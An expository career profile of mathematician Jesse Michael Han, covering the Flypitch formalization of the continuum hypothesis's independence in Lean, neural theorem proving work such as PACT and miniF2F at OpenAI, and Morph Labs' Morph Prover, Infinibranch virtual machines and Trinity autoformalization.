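# Jesse Michael Han: a career from formal mathematics at Pittsburgh to Math Inc.

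## Mathematical logic, Lean and the continuum hypothesis at Pittsburgh

Jesse Michael Han is a mathematician who works on machine-checked proofs and AI systems that write them. According to the speaker biography in AI Engineer's *Jesse Han*, Han is co-founder and chief executive of Math Inc., which builds software that turns advanced mathematics into proofs a computer can check. Han earlier worked as a researcher at OpenAI and founded Morph Labs. Before that, at the University of Pittsburgh, Han and Floris van Doorn produced a machine-checked proof that the continuum hypothesis is independent of the usual axioms of set theory.

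### What a checked proof guarantees

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written as code, down to the axioms and the rules of logic. Formalization means writing a definition, theorem or proof in such code. Most of Han's work uses Lean, which is both a proof assistant and a programming language. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft and persuaded the company to make it open source, as Hales recounts in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In 2017 Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started mathlib, the shared community library of mathematics formalized in Lean, from parts of Lean's core library. Users can cite results from mathlib, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, instead of proving them again. The library now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code from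 more than 700 contributors.

A user can write a Lean proof directly as a term, an expression that spells out the whole argument, or as a script of tactics, which are commands that build the term piece by piece. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains that both methods produce a single term, which is checked by Lean's core program, the kernel. Tactics can therefore be complex or even buggy without making Lean accept an invalid proof, because the kernel rejects any incorrect term they produce. The same check applies when a neural network proposes the proof steps.

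The kernel's approval establishes only that the formal statement follows from the axioms behind the proof, and those axioms can be bad. In overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, a Lean tutorial, the reader adds the axiom 2 = 3, and Lean then accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 6. The placeholder "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof, has a similar effect, so a finished formalization contains none. Stray axioms are easy to find because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. The kernel can also have bugs, and de Moura published a post-mortem on one in August 2026.

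Checking that the statement is the right one is harder. Jason Rute, who had earlier worked with Han on machine learning for theorem proving, gave a small example in September 2025 in Poiroux's forum thread *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (2025). Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that 1/2 is less than 1 and types the statement without naming a number type. Lean treats the numerals as natural numbers, where division drops the remainder, so 1/2 is 0 and the accepted theorem amounts to 0 < 1. The theorem is true and its proof is correct, but it is useless to anyone who wanted a fact about fractions. This is a misformalization, a formal statement that passes the checker but does not express what its author meant.

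Auguste Poiroux, who had announced a large formalization for Math Inc. in that thread, replied that this had happened a few times during the project. A case from January 2026 had the same cause. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes an inequality in which natural-number division had turned n^(3/2) into n^1. The AI system AlphaProof quickly proved the misstated inequality. Terence Tao said he was probably to blame because he had not reviewed the machine-written statement carefully enough.

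Some misformalizations come to light because they cannot be proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) contains a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The statement compiles in Lean, but no proof of it will. The dangerous errors are those that leave a statement true and easier to prove than the one intended. Finding them requires reading the statement and every definition it depends on. In a recent formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, the crucial definitions run to about 5,600 lines, according to Xena.

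### From McMaster to Pittsburgh

Han started in mathematical logic. As a second-year master's student at McMaster University, Han described an interest in model theory, "especially from the perspective of categorical logic", in a profile on nLab, a wiki for category theory. Model theory studies how a set of axioms relates to the structures that satisfy it, which are called its models. Categorical logic studies the same relation using category theory, in which the maps between structures matter as much as the structures themselves.

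The master's thesis, which Han's research page lists as *Reconstruction problems for first-order theories*, is in this area, as are talks and posters from 2016 to 2018 at Notre Dame, Wrocław, Harvard and elsewhere. Several concern strong conceptual completeness, Michael Makkai's theorem that the category of a theory's models, with some extra structure, determines the theory up to a suitable equivalence. Han also helped write up notes from a 2017 course by the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, who later became one of Lean's best-known advocates.

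Han then earned his doctorate at Pittsburgh under Thomas Hales. AI Engineer's biography and an investor's profile, Hack VC's *why we invested in math inc*, both name Hales as his supervisor, but neither gives a year. No reliable public source gives the dissertation's title or date. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Thomas Callister Hales* lists 15 students and omits Han, but the omission means little because volunteers supply the entries.

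Hales became interested in formal proof through work on the Kepler conjecture, which dates from 1611 and holds that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In 1998 Hales announced a proof that combined a long written argument with heavy computer calculation, but after years of work the referees could not vouch for all of it. Hales then organized a formal proof, which was published in 2017 and, by Hales's own figures, took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines of proof scripts. The project used older proof assistants than Lean, but Hales had attended a Lean seminar that Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon ran in 2015. By the time of Han's doctorate, Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon had a joint Lean group that included Avigad and Carneiro.

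### The Flypitch project

Van Doorn, then also in Pittsburgh's mathematics department, had co-authored the 2015 paper that described Lean. His project with Han was named Flypitch, after "formally proving the independence of the continuum hypothesis", and the Sloan Foundation paid for it.

Georg Cantor put forward the continuum hypothesis in 1878. He had shown that infinite sets come in different sizes and that there are more real numbers than natural numbers. The hypothesis is that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. In standard notation, ℵ₀ is the size of the set of natural numbers, ℵ₁ is the next infinite size and ℵ₂ is the one after that, so the hypothesis is that the set of real numbers has size ℵ₁. David Hilbert placed it first on his list of 23 open problems.

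The continuum hypothesis is independent of the standard axioms of set theory, meaning that they can neither prove nor refute it. These axioms are known as ZFC, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice. Kurt Gödel proved in 1938 that ZFC cannot refute the hypothesis, and in 1963 Paul Cohen proved that ZFC cannot prove it either, using a method he invented called forcing. Cohen won a Fields Medal for the work.

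Independence is a claim about what proofs exist, so to formalize it, Han and van Doorn had to define proofs as objects in Lean. *A formalization of forcing and the unprovability of the continuum hypothesis* (Han and van Doorn, 2019) describes the encoding. It starts with a language, which is a collection of function and relation symbols sorted by the number of arguments each takes. Formulas are a Lean data type labeled with the number of arguments still missing, which is 0 for a complete formula. Lean's type checker rejects anything else where it expects a complete formula, so nobody has to prove separately that a formula is well formed. A proof is a tree built using only eight rules, such as the rule that B can be derived from A and "A implies B". A formula is provable if such a tree exists for it.

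Within this system Han and van Doorn wrote out ZFC, adding symbols for the empty set, ordered pairs, unions, power sets (the power set P(x) is the set of all subsets of x) and the set ω of natural numbers. The continuum hypothesis became a sentence about ordinals, the sets that serve as standard yardsticks for size:

CH := ∀x, Ord(x) ⇒ (x ≤ ω or P(ω) ≤ x)

Here x ≤ y means that some function maps a subset of y onto x. The power set of ω has the same size as the real numbers, so the sentence means that no ordinal is strictly between ω and the real numbers in size.

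The usual way to show that a theory cannot prove a statement is to use the soundness theorem, which says that whatever a theory proves holds in every model of the theory. A single model of ZFC in which the continuum hypothesis (CH) fails therefore shows that ZFC cannot prove CH. Han and van Doorn used a more flexible kind of model, the Boolean-valued model, which Dana Scott and Robert Solovay developed in the 1960s as a simplification of Cohen's method. In such a model, the truth value of a sentence is an element of a complete Boolean algebra B, so the sentence need not be simply true or false. B is a system of values with operations for "and", "or" and "not" (including infinite "ands" and "ors"), a top value ⊤ for full truth and a bottom value ⊥ for falsehood. Soundness then means that the truth value of a conclusion is at least as high as the combined value of the premises. If all the axioms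 of ZFC have value ⊤ and CH does not, ZFC cannot prove CH.

Scott made these models less strange with an analogy to probability. The truth values are the events of a probability space, ignoring events of probability zero. The truth value of the statement that x belongs to y is then an event, which has a probability, and the objects of the model behave like random sets.

The Lean version of the construction is short. Peter Aczel had shown how to represent sets in type theory, the kind of foundation Lean uses, and mathlib already contained a version by Carneiro. In that version, a set consists of a type α of labels and a function A that assigns to each label a previously built set, which is one of the members. Han and van Doorn added a third component, a function from the labels to a complete Boolean algebra B, which gives each potential member a truth value. To compute the truth value of "x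 belongs to y", one combines the value attached to each label a of y with the value of "x equals A(a)", then takes the supremum over all the labels. They proved that the result is a model of ZFC for every such B. The axiom of choice was the hardest to verify.

Every ordinary set x has a counterpart in the new model, with the value ⊤ attached to all its members. The counterpart may behave differently from the original. For example, two infinite sets of different sizes have counterparts of equal size if the new model contains a function that pairs off the counterparts' members. The skill in forcing lies in choosing B, which controls which new functions and subsets appear.

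### Making the hypothesis fail, then hold

To make the hypothesis fail, the model needs at least ℵ₂ different sets of natural numbers. Han and van Doorn followed Cohen's idea and looked at all functions f that assign 0 or 1 to each pair (ν, n), where ν ranges over ℵ₂ labels and n over the natural numbers. Their truth values are the regular open sets of such functions, meaning open sets equal to the interior of their own closure. For each label ν they defined a new set of natural numbers by giving "n belongs to the set" the truth value

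{f : f(ν, n) = 1}

The result is ℵ₂ new sets of natural numbers, and Han and van Doorn proved that they differ from one another inside the model.

The argument would still fail if the counterparts of ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ had collapsed to the same size. Suppose some function in the model maps ℵ₁ onto ℵ₂, with a truth value above ⊥. Then for each β in ℵ₂ there is an η in ℵ₁ for which "the function sends η to β" has a value above ⊥. There are more β's than η's, so uncountably many β's must share one η. Since a function sends η to only one β, the truth values of these statements are mutually exclusive. Han and van Doorn proved that their algebra contains no uncountable family of mutually exclusive non-⊥ values, a property called the countable chain condition, so no such function exists. The same argument shows that ω and ℵ₁ differ in size, so ℵ₁ lies strictly between the natural numbers and their power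 set.

To prove the countable chain condition, Han and van Doorn needed the Δ-system lemma, a result in infinite combinatorics. In the case they needed, any uncountable family of finite sets has an uncountable subfamily in which every two members have the same intersection. Textbook proofs assume "without loss of generality" that the sets have a convenient form, but in a proof assistant someone has to derive the general case from the convenient one. In *A Formal Proof of the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (2020), Han and van Doorn count the lemma among the most involved parts of this half of the project.

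Han announced that half on 5 April 2019 in the Lean forum thread *Flypitch* (2019), and the paper appeared at the conference on Interactive Theorem Proving (ITP) in Portland that September. For the remaining half, the two planned to use other methods, including Gödel's, which considers only "constructible" sets, but they stayed with Boolean-valued models and used a different algebra.

The hypothesis holds if some function maps ℵ₁ onto the power set of ω. This time the algebra comes from partial functions that assign sets of natural numbers to countably many elements of ℵ₁. In the resulting model, these partial functions fit together into a complete function from the counterpart of ℵ₁ onto the counterpart of the power set. The proof must then show that these counterparts are the model's own ℵ₁ and its own power set of ω. If the model contained new sets of natural numbers, the function might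 miss them.

A property called σ-closure rules that out. The union of an endless sequence of countable pieces, each extending the one before, is again a countable piece. For any function on the natural numbers in the new model, one can settle its values one at a time, passing to a larger piece at each step, and the union of the pieces settles them all. The function therefore already existed outside the model. No new sets of natural numbers or new countable ordinals appear, so the hypothesis has value ⊤.

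The argument that makes the hypothesis hold is no longer on paper than the one that makes it fail, but it was much harder to formalize. It had to exclude every intermediate size rather than exhibit one, so Han and van Doorn had to build the model's own ℵ₁ and a theory of ordinals inside the model. They could find no published account of this step in purely Boolean-valued terms. Their library for set theory inside the model grew from 2,723 lines of code after the first forcing argument to 7,020 after the second. Neither paper gives a total for the whole project.

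Han announced the complete result on 20 September 2019. David Michael Roberts remarked in the *Flypitch* thread that it had taken just over a year, "starting from having to define first-order logic". Buzzard told Han to get started on Fermat's Last Theorem. The second paper appeared at the conference on Certified Programs and Proofs (CPP) in New Orleans in January 2020.

### What the formal proof added

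Flypitch was the first formalization of the full independence of the continuum hypothesis in a single proof assistant. Nobody had doubted the theorem, so the contribution was to the practice of formal proof. The result was number 24 on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems to formalize, a common measure of progress in the field, and in 2019 it was one of six not yet formalized. Lawrence Paulson had formalized a good deal of set theory in the proof assistant Isabelle, and Gunther, Pagano and Sánchez Terraf's *First steps towards a formalization of Forcing* (2018) had begun formalizing Cohen's method by a more traditional route.

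Set theorists usually present forcing within set theory, over a given model of ZFC. Han and van Doorn found that they didn't need to start from such a model, because Lean's universe of types could take its place. Textbooks state independence with the proviso "if ZFC is consistent", because an inconsistent theory proves everything. The Lean theorem omits this proviso because Lean's foundations are strong enough to construct a model of ZFC, though the result still relies on those foundations.

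This proof also raises the question of whether the formal statement is the right one. The theorem concerns a version of ZFC with extra symbols and one particular wording of the hypothesis. Logicians know that these are equivalent to the usual versions, but Han and van Doorn had not proved the equivalence in Lean. They listed it as future work so that sceptical users could check the version they preferred. In 2019 they also described their library as "nowhere near" one that a set theorist could use to verify research. Others later completed a formalization of the traditional approach, forcing over countable transitive models, in Isabelle, and described it in *The formal verification of the ctm approach to forcing* (2022).

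There is no record of how the two divided the work. Hack VC, an investor in Math Inc., credits Han with leading Flypitch. The papers list Han first, and as corresponding author in 2019, but do not specify what each person contributed.

Reasoning with Boolean truth values produces many trivial goals, such as showing that a long nested "and" implies one of its own parts. Han and van Doorn at first proved these by hand. Later they noticed that a ≤ b holds exactly when every value below a is also below b, and that Lean's ordinary tactics for handling assumptions could prove such goals in this form. They used this observation to build a library of tactics that let a user write what looked like an ordinary logical proof while Lean did the algebra. Among the lessons they drew in 2019 was that they should have built it sooner. In the 2020 paper they sketched a system that would send such goals to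 an automatic theorem prover and translate its answers back into checked proofs. By then Han was also writing papers on neural networks that speed up automatic solvers.

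## Teaching machines to prove theorems, from SAT solvers to OpenAI

In 2020 Han published several papers on programs that search for proofs and solutions. Some of this work concerned SAT solvers, which try to find true-or-false values for a logical formula's variables that make the formula true, or prove that none exist. A solver makes tens of thousands of guesses a second, too many to consult a neural network about each one. While with the Automated Reasoning Group at Amazon Web Services, Han trained a graph neural network that only occasionally re-ranks the variables for the solver to try first (Han 2020, *Enhancing SAT solvers with glue variable predictions*). It improved the score of CaDiCaL, a leading solver, by 1.67% and 1.38% on two sets of competition problems. For comparison, the winners of the three most recent competitions had beaten second place by an average of 1.15%.

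Han wrote two other papers that year with Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research. In *Automatically Building Diagrams for Olympiad Geometry Problems*, Krueger, Han and Selsam (2020) turned the conditions of a geometry problem into a numerical optimization whose solutions are diagrams. Their language could express 36 of the 39 geometry problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) since 2000, and their program found diagrams for 94% of those on average.

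The other paper, *Universal Policies for Software-Defined MDPs* (2020), introduced "oracle-guided decision programming", in which a programmer leaves some choices open and a neural network guides them. Selsam and Han built a small language of this kind with de Moura and Patrice Godefroid. The network receives an exact encoding of the program's state instead of a prompt in English. After training on hundreds of small synthetic tasks, it performed competently on tasks outside its training data.

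Han's best-known work of the period built on GPT-f, a language model that OpenAI had trained to write proofs for the proof assistant Metamath. Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever wrote the GPT-f paper, *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020), with help on synthetic data from Poiroux, who later announced the Math Inc. formalization. Hack VC mistakenly calls Han a co-author of the paper. Han helped bring GPT-f to Lean and find a better way to train it there.

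### Proof artifact co-training

In neural theorem proving, a trained network proposes proof steps and a proof assistant checks them. The obvious training data is human-written proofs. Rute, a logician then working on agricultural data for a software company, extracted the proof steps from mathlib. Each example pairs a tactic state (the goals still to prove and the assumptions available) with the tactic a person used next.

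Such data is scarce because specialists have to write it. In *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, Han, Rute and colleagues (2021) cite an estimate of 2.5 person-years per megabyte of formalized mathematics. At the time mathlib held almost 500,000 lines, which is little data for a large language model. When trained on the human steps alone, the model therefore began to memorize the examples and stopped improving on other theorems after about 1 billion tokens, or word fragments.

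Han and Rute, together with Yuhuai Wu, Ed Ayers and Polu, found more data in the proof terms that Lean builds from people's tactics. These terms include details that the tactics found through automatic search. For example, the proof term for the theorem that "p and q" implies "q and p" is a function that takes a proof h of "p and q" and returns a pair made of the second half of h followed by the first half. Each half is itself a small proof. Hiding "the second half of h" in the term creates a new exercise, to prove q from h, with a known answer.

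The extraction program visits every part of every proof term in this way, so a single theorem can yield many exercises. Han and colleagues defined nine kinds of task. The two closest to ordinary proving were to predict the next lemma to apply and to write out the complete missing term. In the other seven, the model had to:

- fill the gap using only the surrounding term
- predict the statement that the missing part proves
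- write out a tactic state with all the details that Lean normally leaves implicit
- do the same for a proof term
- decide whether the missing part uses a given lemma
- pick out the assumptions it uses
- guess a theorem's name from its statement

They called the method proof artifact co-training, or PACT. "Co-training" means they shuffled these tasks together with the human proof steps in one training run. The model was an 837-million-parameter Transformer, the same type of network as GPT-3, and had already trained on general web text and mathematical text. With the PACT tasks added, it could train on 71 billion tokens before it began to overfit.

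To prove a theorem, a search program keeps a queue of unfinished proofs. It takes the most promising one and gives its tactic state to the model, which returns a list of candidate tactics with scores. Lean runs each candidate, and the program discards any that cause errors. Each tactic that advances the proof produces a new unfinished proof, which joins the queue. The search ends when a proof has no goals left, the queue is empty, or the program reaches its limit of 512 rounds or ten minutes.

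The model writes tactics as free text, so it can supply expressions that don't appear in the goal. For instance, to prove that some number x satisfies x + 3 = 0, a prover has to supply −3. Several earlier provers couldn't create new expressions like this because they picked a command from a fixed list and filled in its arguments from existing material.

Han and colleagues tested the model on 3,071 mathlib theorems that they had kept out of training. It proved 32.2% of them when trained on human steps alone and 48.4% when trained with PACT. A search using a fixed list of standard Lean tactics proved 9.9%. Training on the extra tasks first and the human steps afterwards gave 44.0%, so some of the gain came from training on both together. To check whether the extra tasks helped only by discouraging memorization, the team also trained a model on human steps with dropout, a standard way to reduce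 memorization, and that model proved 33.6%.

When test theorems are chosen at random, some can appear as lemmas in proofs from the training set. Han and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 2,807 theorems added to mathlib in the five weeks after the last data extraction. The model proved 37.1% of them, a good result given that they often involved unfamiliar definitions. But many of the new theorems were routine, and the fixed-list search proved 21.8% of the full set. The model's lead over that search was about 15 percentage points, compared with 38 in the first test.

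### The gptf tactic

Lean users could try the model before the paper came out. In *Lean GPT-f beta*, Han (2021) announced a public test on the Lean forum on 18 January 2021, four weeks before he presented PACT there. The tool, *lean-gptf*, added a tactic called gptf to Lean. When a user types it in an unfinished proof, the tool sends the current tactic state to OpenAI's servers and gets back a batch of suggestions. It runs each one in Lean and displays those that work for the user to choose from. Users can also see the failed suggestions, which can help because the model tended to propose long chains of rewriting steps, and the first few steps often worked even when the whole chain did not.

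By 15 February, mathlib had accepted 36 changes that listed lean-gptf as a co-author. Some of them shortened existing proofs, and more than a third of the proofs the models found were shorter than the human versions. Experienced Lean users described some of the new proofs as "nontrivial" and "clever".

When Jiang (2023) asked on the forum how to get access to the service, Rute replied that the model was no longer online. According to its developers, *llmstep*, a 2023 tool that connects Lean to any language model, was inspired by gpt-f.

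### The miniF2F benchmark

The PACT results were hard to compare with those of other groups because each group tested its prover on theorems from one proof assistant's library, and many of those theorems are technical lemmas with no counterpart elsewhere. *MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) offered a common test. "F2F" stands for "formal-to-formal", meaning that the prover receives a problem already written in a proof assistant's language and must return a proof that the assistant accepts. The name comes from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal by Selsam and others to build an AI that wins an IMO gold medal under those conditions.

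The benchmark has 488 problems, half for validation (checking progress during development) and half for the final test. Forty come from the IMO and 120 from two American contests, the AMC and the harder AIME. Another 260 come from MATH, an existing collection of school competition problems graded by difficulty, and the remaining 68 are custom exercises in algebra, number theory and induction. The first version covered Metamath and Lean, with partial versions for Isabelle and HOL Light. The Isabelle statements were added to the repository in March 2022, according to *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022).

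People wrote all the formal statements by hand, spending about 15 minutes on each and half as long reviewing it. The benchmark has little geometry or combinatorics because most proof assistants had weak libraries for them. The formal version of a contest question that begins "find all" has to include the answer, so the prover only needs to confirm it, which can be much easier than solving the original problem.

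Zheng and colleagues measured the first baselines on the 244 test problems. In one attempt per problem, GPT-f for Metamath proved 1.3%, and the PACT version for Lean proved 24.6%. With eight attempts, they proved 1.6% and 29.2%. Because both models had similar training budgets, Zheng and colleagues attributed most of the difference to Lean's powerful tactics. One problem is to prove that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2. The Lean model solved it in one line by calling nlinarith, a tactic for inequalities, and supplying the facts that a², b² and (a − b)² are never negative. The tactic could not finish without such hints, and the same proof in Metamath takes a very large number of small steps.

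The best provers now solve nearly all of miniF2F when they start from the formal statements, but starting from the original English is harder. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) tested systems that had to formalize each problem and then prove it, and the best result was about 40%. They traced much of the shortfall to the benchmark, where the English and formal statements of more than half the problems did not match. On their corrected version, the best result rose to 70%.

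### Searching, training and searching again

The PACT paper ended with a warning that any method limited to a fixed set of theorems would eventually run out of new material. Programs that play Go avoid this by playing against themselves, since the opponent improves along with the player. A prover has no opponent, and it learns nothing from a statement so hard that every attempt fails. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) used a large collection of statements of varied difficulty in place of an opponent. The statements did not need to come with proofs, which made them much easier to produce.

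In each round, the current model first attempts every statement. The program breaks the successful proofs into training examples, then retrains a base model on the human steps from mathlib and the examples from all rounds so far to produce the next round's model. Training on proofs of easier statements can help the model prove harder ones. The model also learns to estimate how long a proof each goal will need, on an 11-point scale from "no proof found" to "very short", and the search tries the goals with the shortest estimated proofs first.

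Polu and colleagues ran this loop for eight rounds on about 25,000 mathlib theorems, which raised the share of held-out mathlib theorems the model proved in a single attempt from 56.3% to 62.6%. By the end, the model had generated more than 90% of its training data.

A second experiment tested whether the loop could progress from easy problems to hard ones. The team generated 5,600 inequalities by combining textbook results, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, nested to varying depths. The loop proved six of the 800 inequalities at the deepest level, although it had never received a proof at that level. A model that kept searching without retraining proved none of them.

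For miniF2F, the team added 327 statements they formalized by hand, 302 from problem-solving textbooks and 25 from MATH. The loop eventually proved 100 of them. The table gives the share of miniF2F problems proved at each stage.

| Model | Test, 1 attempt | Test, 8 attempts | Test, 64 attempts | Validation, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACT (2021) | 24.6% | 29.2% | – | 29.3% |
| Before the loop | 25.9% | 31.1% | 33.6% | 35.5% |
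| After the loop on mathlib only | 27.2% | 33.0% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| After the loop on all statements | 29.6% | 34.5% | 36.6% | 41.2% |

The gains on the test problems were modest, and about half came from the loop on mathlib alone. OpenAI's public announcement, *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022), reported an improvement from 29.3% to 41.2%, but those are the validation figures. The corresponding change on the test problems was from 29.2% to 34.5%.

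The problems solved included 26 from the AMC, six from the AIME and two adapted from the IMO, one of them in a much weaker form than the original. Training the final model took about 2,000 days on a single A100, then a top-end AI chip. Polu and colleagues wrote that their models could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps and were still far from competing with the best students. One example in the announcement was misformalized, defining the function f twice when the second definition should have been for g. Bailey (2022) pointed this out in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems* the day the announcement appeared, and Polu confirmed the error.

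Others soon passed these results. In November, Meta AI (2022) announced a prover that had solved ten IMO problems and improved on the best miniF2F score by 20 percent. At the time of OpenAI's announcement, the Metaculus community predicted that an AI would win IMO gold in December 2032, according to *OpenAI solves some formal math olympiad problems*. OpenAI reached gold-medal level sooner, in 2025, using general-purpose reinforcement learning and no formal verification tools, as its researchers explained in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

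In their 2022 paper, Polu and colleagues suggested that machine translation from informal to formal mathematics could one day supply the statements they had written by hand. Han's later work involved this kind of translation, called autoformalization, which Math Inc. built its system Gauss to do.

### Han's position at OpenAI

OpenAI's pages don't list Han's job title or employment dates. Hack VC lists Han as a Senior Research Scientist there, and the affiliations on Han's papers narrow down the dates. The two papers with Selsam, from December 2020, list only Pittsburgh. The miniF2F paper of September 2021 lists both Pittsburgh and OpenAI, and the curriculum paper of February 2022 lists only OpenAI. Han's most frequent collaborator was Polu, who co-wrote PACT, miniF2F and the curriculum paper. OpenAI co-founder Sutskever also worked on the curriculum paper and signed the public announcement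 with Polu and Han.

In these years Han also co-wrote LISA, a 2021 paper on language models for Isabelle, with Albert Jiang, Wenda Li and Wu. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022) cites it among its predecessors. He also worked with Sutskever, Polu and other OpenAI researchers on translation between human languages.

Han also worked on GPT-4, the general-purpose model that OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI's credits list Han among 15 people under "Optimization & architecture" in the section on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The names are alphabetical, and OpenAI did not specify what each person did.

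## Morph Labs and the founding of Math Inc., 2023 to 2025

After OpenAI, Han co-founded Multi AI and then founded Morph Labs, according to a biography by AI Engineer. The biography gives no founding dates for either company and does not name his partners at Multi AI. Morph was operating by October 2023. In *The Rise of the AI Software Engineer*, a talk from Morph's early days, Han introduced himself as "founder and CEO", and AI Engineer's company profile, *Morph Labs*, names no other founder.

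Morph began by building tools for programmers, not for mathematicians. In that talk Han promised every programmer a "personal AI software engineer" that would know their code better than they did. The first step was the Morph Code Index, a free, open-source database that let people and coding assistants search a codebase in plain English and could also turn the code into training data. Morph had already used it to train a small code-editing model that ran on a laptop, and next used it for a model that wrote Lean.

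### Morph Prover

Han announced that model, Morph Prover v0 7B, on the Lean forum on 13 October 2023, and Morph released it for anyone to download four days later. In the announcement, *Morph Prover v0 7B* (Han, 2023), he called it the first open-source model trained as a conversational assistant for Lean users. Unlike the gptf tactic, it let users ask what a piece of code meant or how to write a statement in Lean.

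Morph made Morph Prover v0 7B by further training (fine-tuning) Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, on more specialized material. The model card, by Han, Yu and colleagues (2023), also titled *Morph Prover v0 7B*, lists Nous Research and Sanmi Koyejo's group at Stanford as collaborators and credits Brando Miranda of Stanford with major contributions. On his own page, *Brando Miranda*, Miranda describes the work as consulting and adds that he helped Morph launch Moogle.ai, a search engine for Lean code. Han reported that the model set a new record for autoformalization on the ProofNet benchmark, but neither the announcement nor the model card gives the score.

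Han openly acknowledged that the model was "not completely trained", used lemmas that did not exist, and mixed up Lean 3 with Lean 4. The two versions have incompatible syntax, and by then mathlib had moved entirely to Lean 4. Mistral's original training data included Lean 3, and Morph had then added code and forum discussions from both the Lean 3 and Lean 4 periods without carefully labeling them by version. When Heather Macbeth pointed out that some of Morph's showcase examples described Lean 4 but contained Lean 3 code, Han proposed generating a few hundred to a few thousand artificial conversations about the difference between the versions and training the model on them.

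Users found other problems. Scott Morrison reported that the model didn't stop when it should and often answered the same question several times. Siddhartha Gadgil was impressed by its explanations of Lean code, though one contained an error. He had asked about a subtraction function that requires a proof that the second number is no larger than the first. The model explained this requirement correctly but then gave 7 minus 10 as an example, which violates it.

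### Copying a running computer

Morph's main product became Morph Cloud, which rents out virtual machines (simulated computers that run on larger physical ones). Its central technology, Infinibranch, saves a machine's complete state, including running programs, and starts copies from that saved state. According to Morph Cloud's documentation, this takes under 250 milliseconds, compared with two to three minutes to start a typical virtual machine.

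The documentation demonstrates this with a counter. A small program on one machine adds 1 to a number every five seconds. The user takes a snapshot while the program is running and starts a second machine from it, where the counter continues from the saved number. A "branch" command starts several such copies at once. *Branch*, another page of Morph Cloud's documentation, explains that the command uses the most recent snapshot, so anyone who wants copies of the machine as it is now has to take a new snapshot first.

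Infinibranch makes trial and error easier for AI agents. A program searching for a Lean proof can always return to an earlier point and try another tactic, but an agent that clicks through a website or installs software ordinarily cannot, because each action changes the conditions for the next. With Infinibranch, the agent can go back to a snapshot or try several actions at once on separate copies of the machine. Restoring a snapshot only undoes changes on the machine itself, so it cannot recall an email the agent has sent.

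Han demonstrated this in 2025 at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference for software developers. In his talk, *The infrastructure for the singularity* (Han, 2025), several agents started from the same prepared snapshot and raced to get a server running on port 8000, using different approaches. One failed and another succeeded, and the next stage of the work continued on the successful machine.

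In a chess demonstration, an agent used software tools as it reasoned about the best move in a position. One tool, which Han called the verifier, was a deliberately restricted chess engine that evaluated positions. In the first run, the agent worked alone and got stuck on an inferior line. In the second, it split the problem among sub-agents, each with an identical copy of the chess environment. It then combined their results and found the correct move in less time than the first run had taken.

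Han called this "reasoning-time branching". He gave no timings and did not say how many positions Morph had tried, so the demonstration shows how the method works but not how much it helps. The chess engine was also a much weaker verifier than Lean, because its evaluation of a position is usually an estimate.

### Trinity and the abc conjecture

Morph applied the same approach to mathematics in Trinity, an autoformalization system. At the Big Proof meeting in Cambridge in June 2025, Morph presented Trinity's formalization of a theorem about the abc conjecture.

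The conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The radical of a number n, written rad(n), is the product of its distinct prime factors, so rad(72) = 2 × 3 = 6, because 72 = 2³ × 3². Usually rad(abc) is larger than c. For 2 + 3 = 5 it is 30. For 1 + 8 = 9 it is only 6, and such cases are rare. The conjecture is that for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples satisfy

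rad(abc) < c^(1−ε)

Trinity formalized a classical theorem of Nicolaas de Bruijn that is much weaker than the abc conjecture. It allows infinitely many exceptions, but at most a constant times N^(2/3) among numbers up to N. For N = 1 million, N^(2/3) is 10,000, while there are about 300 billion triples. The title of Morph Labs' code repository, *The abc conjecture almost always*, refers to this contrast. The Lean theorem covers only values of ε below 1/100, but the bound also holds for larger ε, because increasing ε only shortens the list of exceptions.

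According to the repository, Trinity produced all the statements, proofs and documentation. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a newsletter, reports that the formalization has 3,599 lines of Lean and that Trinity worked from a human-made blueprint of 67 lemmas. As Kevin Buzzard understood it, the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman had broken the argument into a series of statements and noted which earlier ones each relied on, without writing out the proofs. Eric Wieser reported on the Lean forum that the team added detail to the blueprint when Trinity could not prove some of the lemmas. His impression was that this did not happen often, and he compared it to the help human contributors get when they are stuck.

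This was less automatic than Morph's publicity suggested. The mailing-list post *Trinity* (Shkotin, 2025) quotes a description of a system that "systematically processes entire papers". In the forum thread *Autoformalization of the probabilistic abc-conjecture* (Srinivas, 2025), Jason Rute noted the mismatch on the day of the announcement. Srivatsa Srinivas asked there how much "Ouija boarding" had gone into the blueprint, or how often people had edited it until the machine produced the result they wanted. Srinivas added that this could still be a valid way to formalize mathematics, since Lean checks the outcome.

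There was good evidence that Trinity had proved the intended theorem. Bhavik Mehta and a colleague had written their own Lean definitions for the problem before any AI was involved. Mehta proved in Lean that Trinity's definitions matched theirs, then derived his own version of the theorem from Trinity's. Martin Dvořák compiled the code independently and found that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

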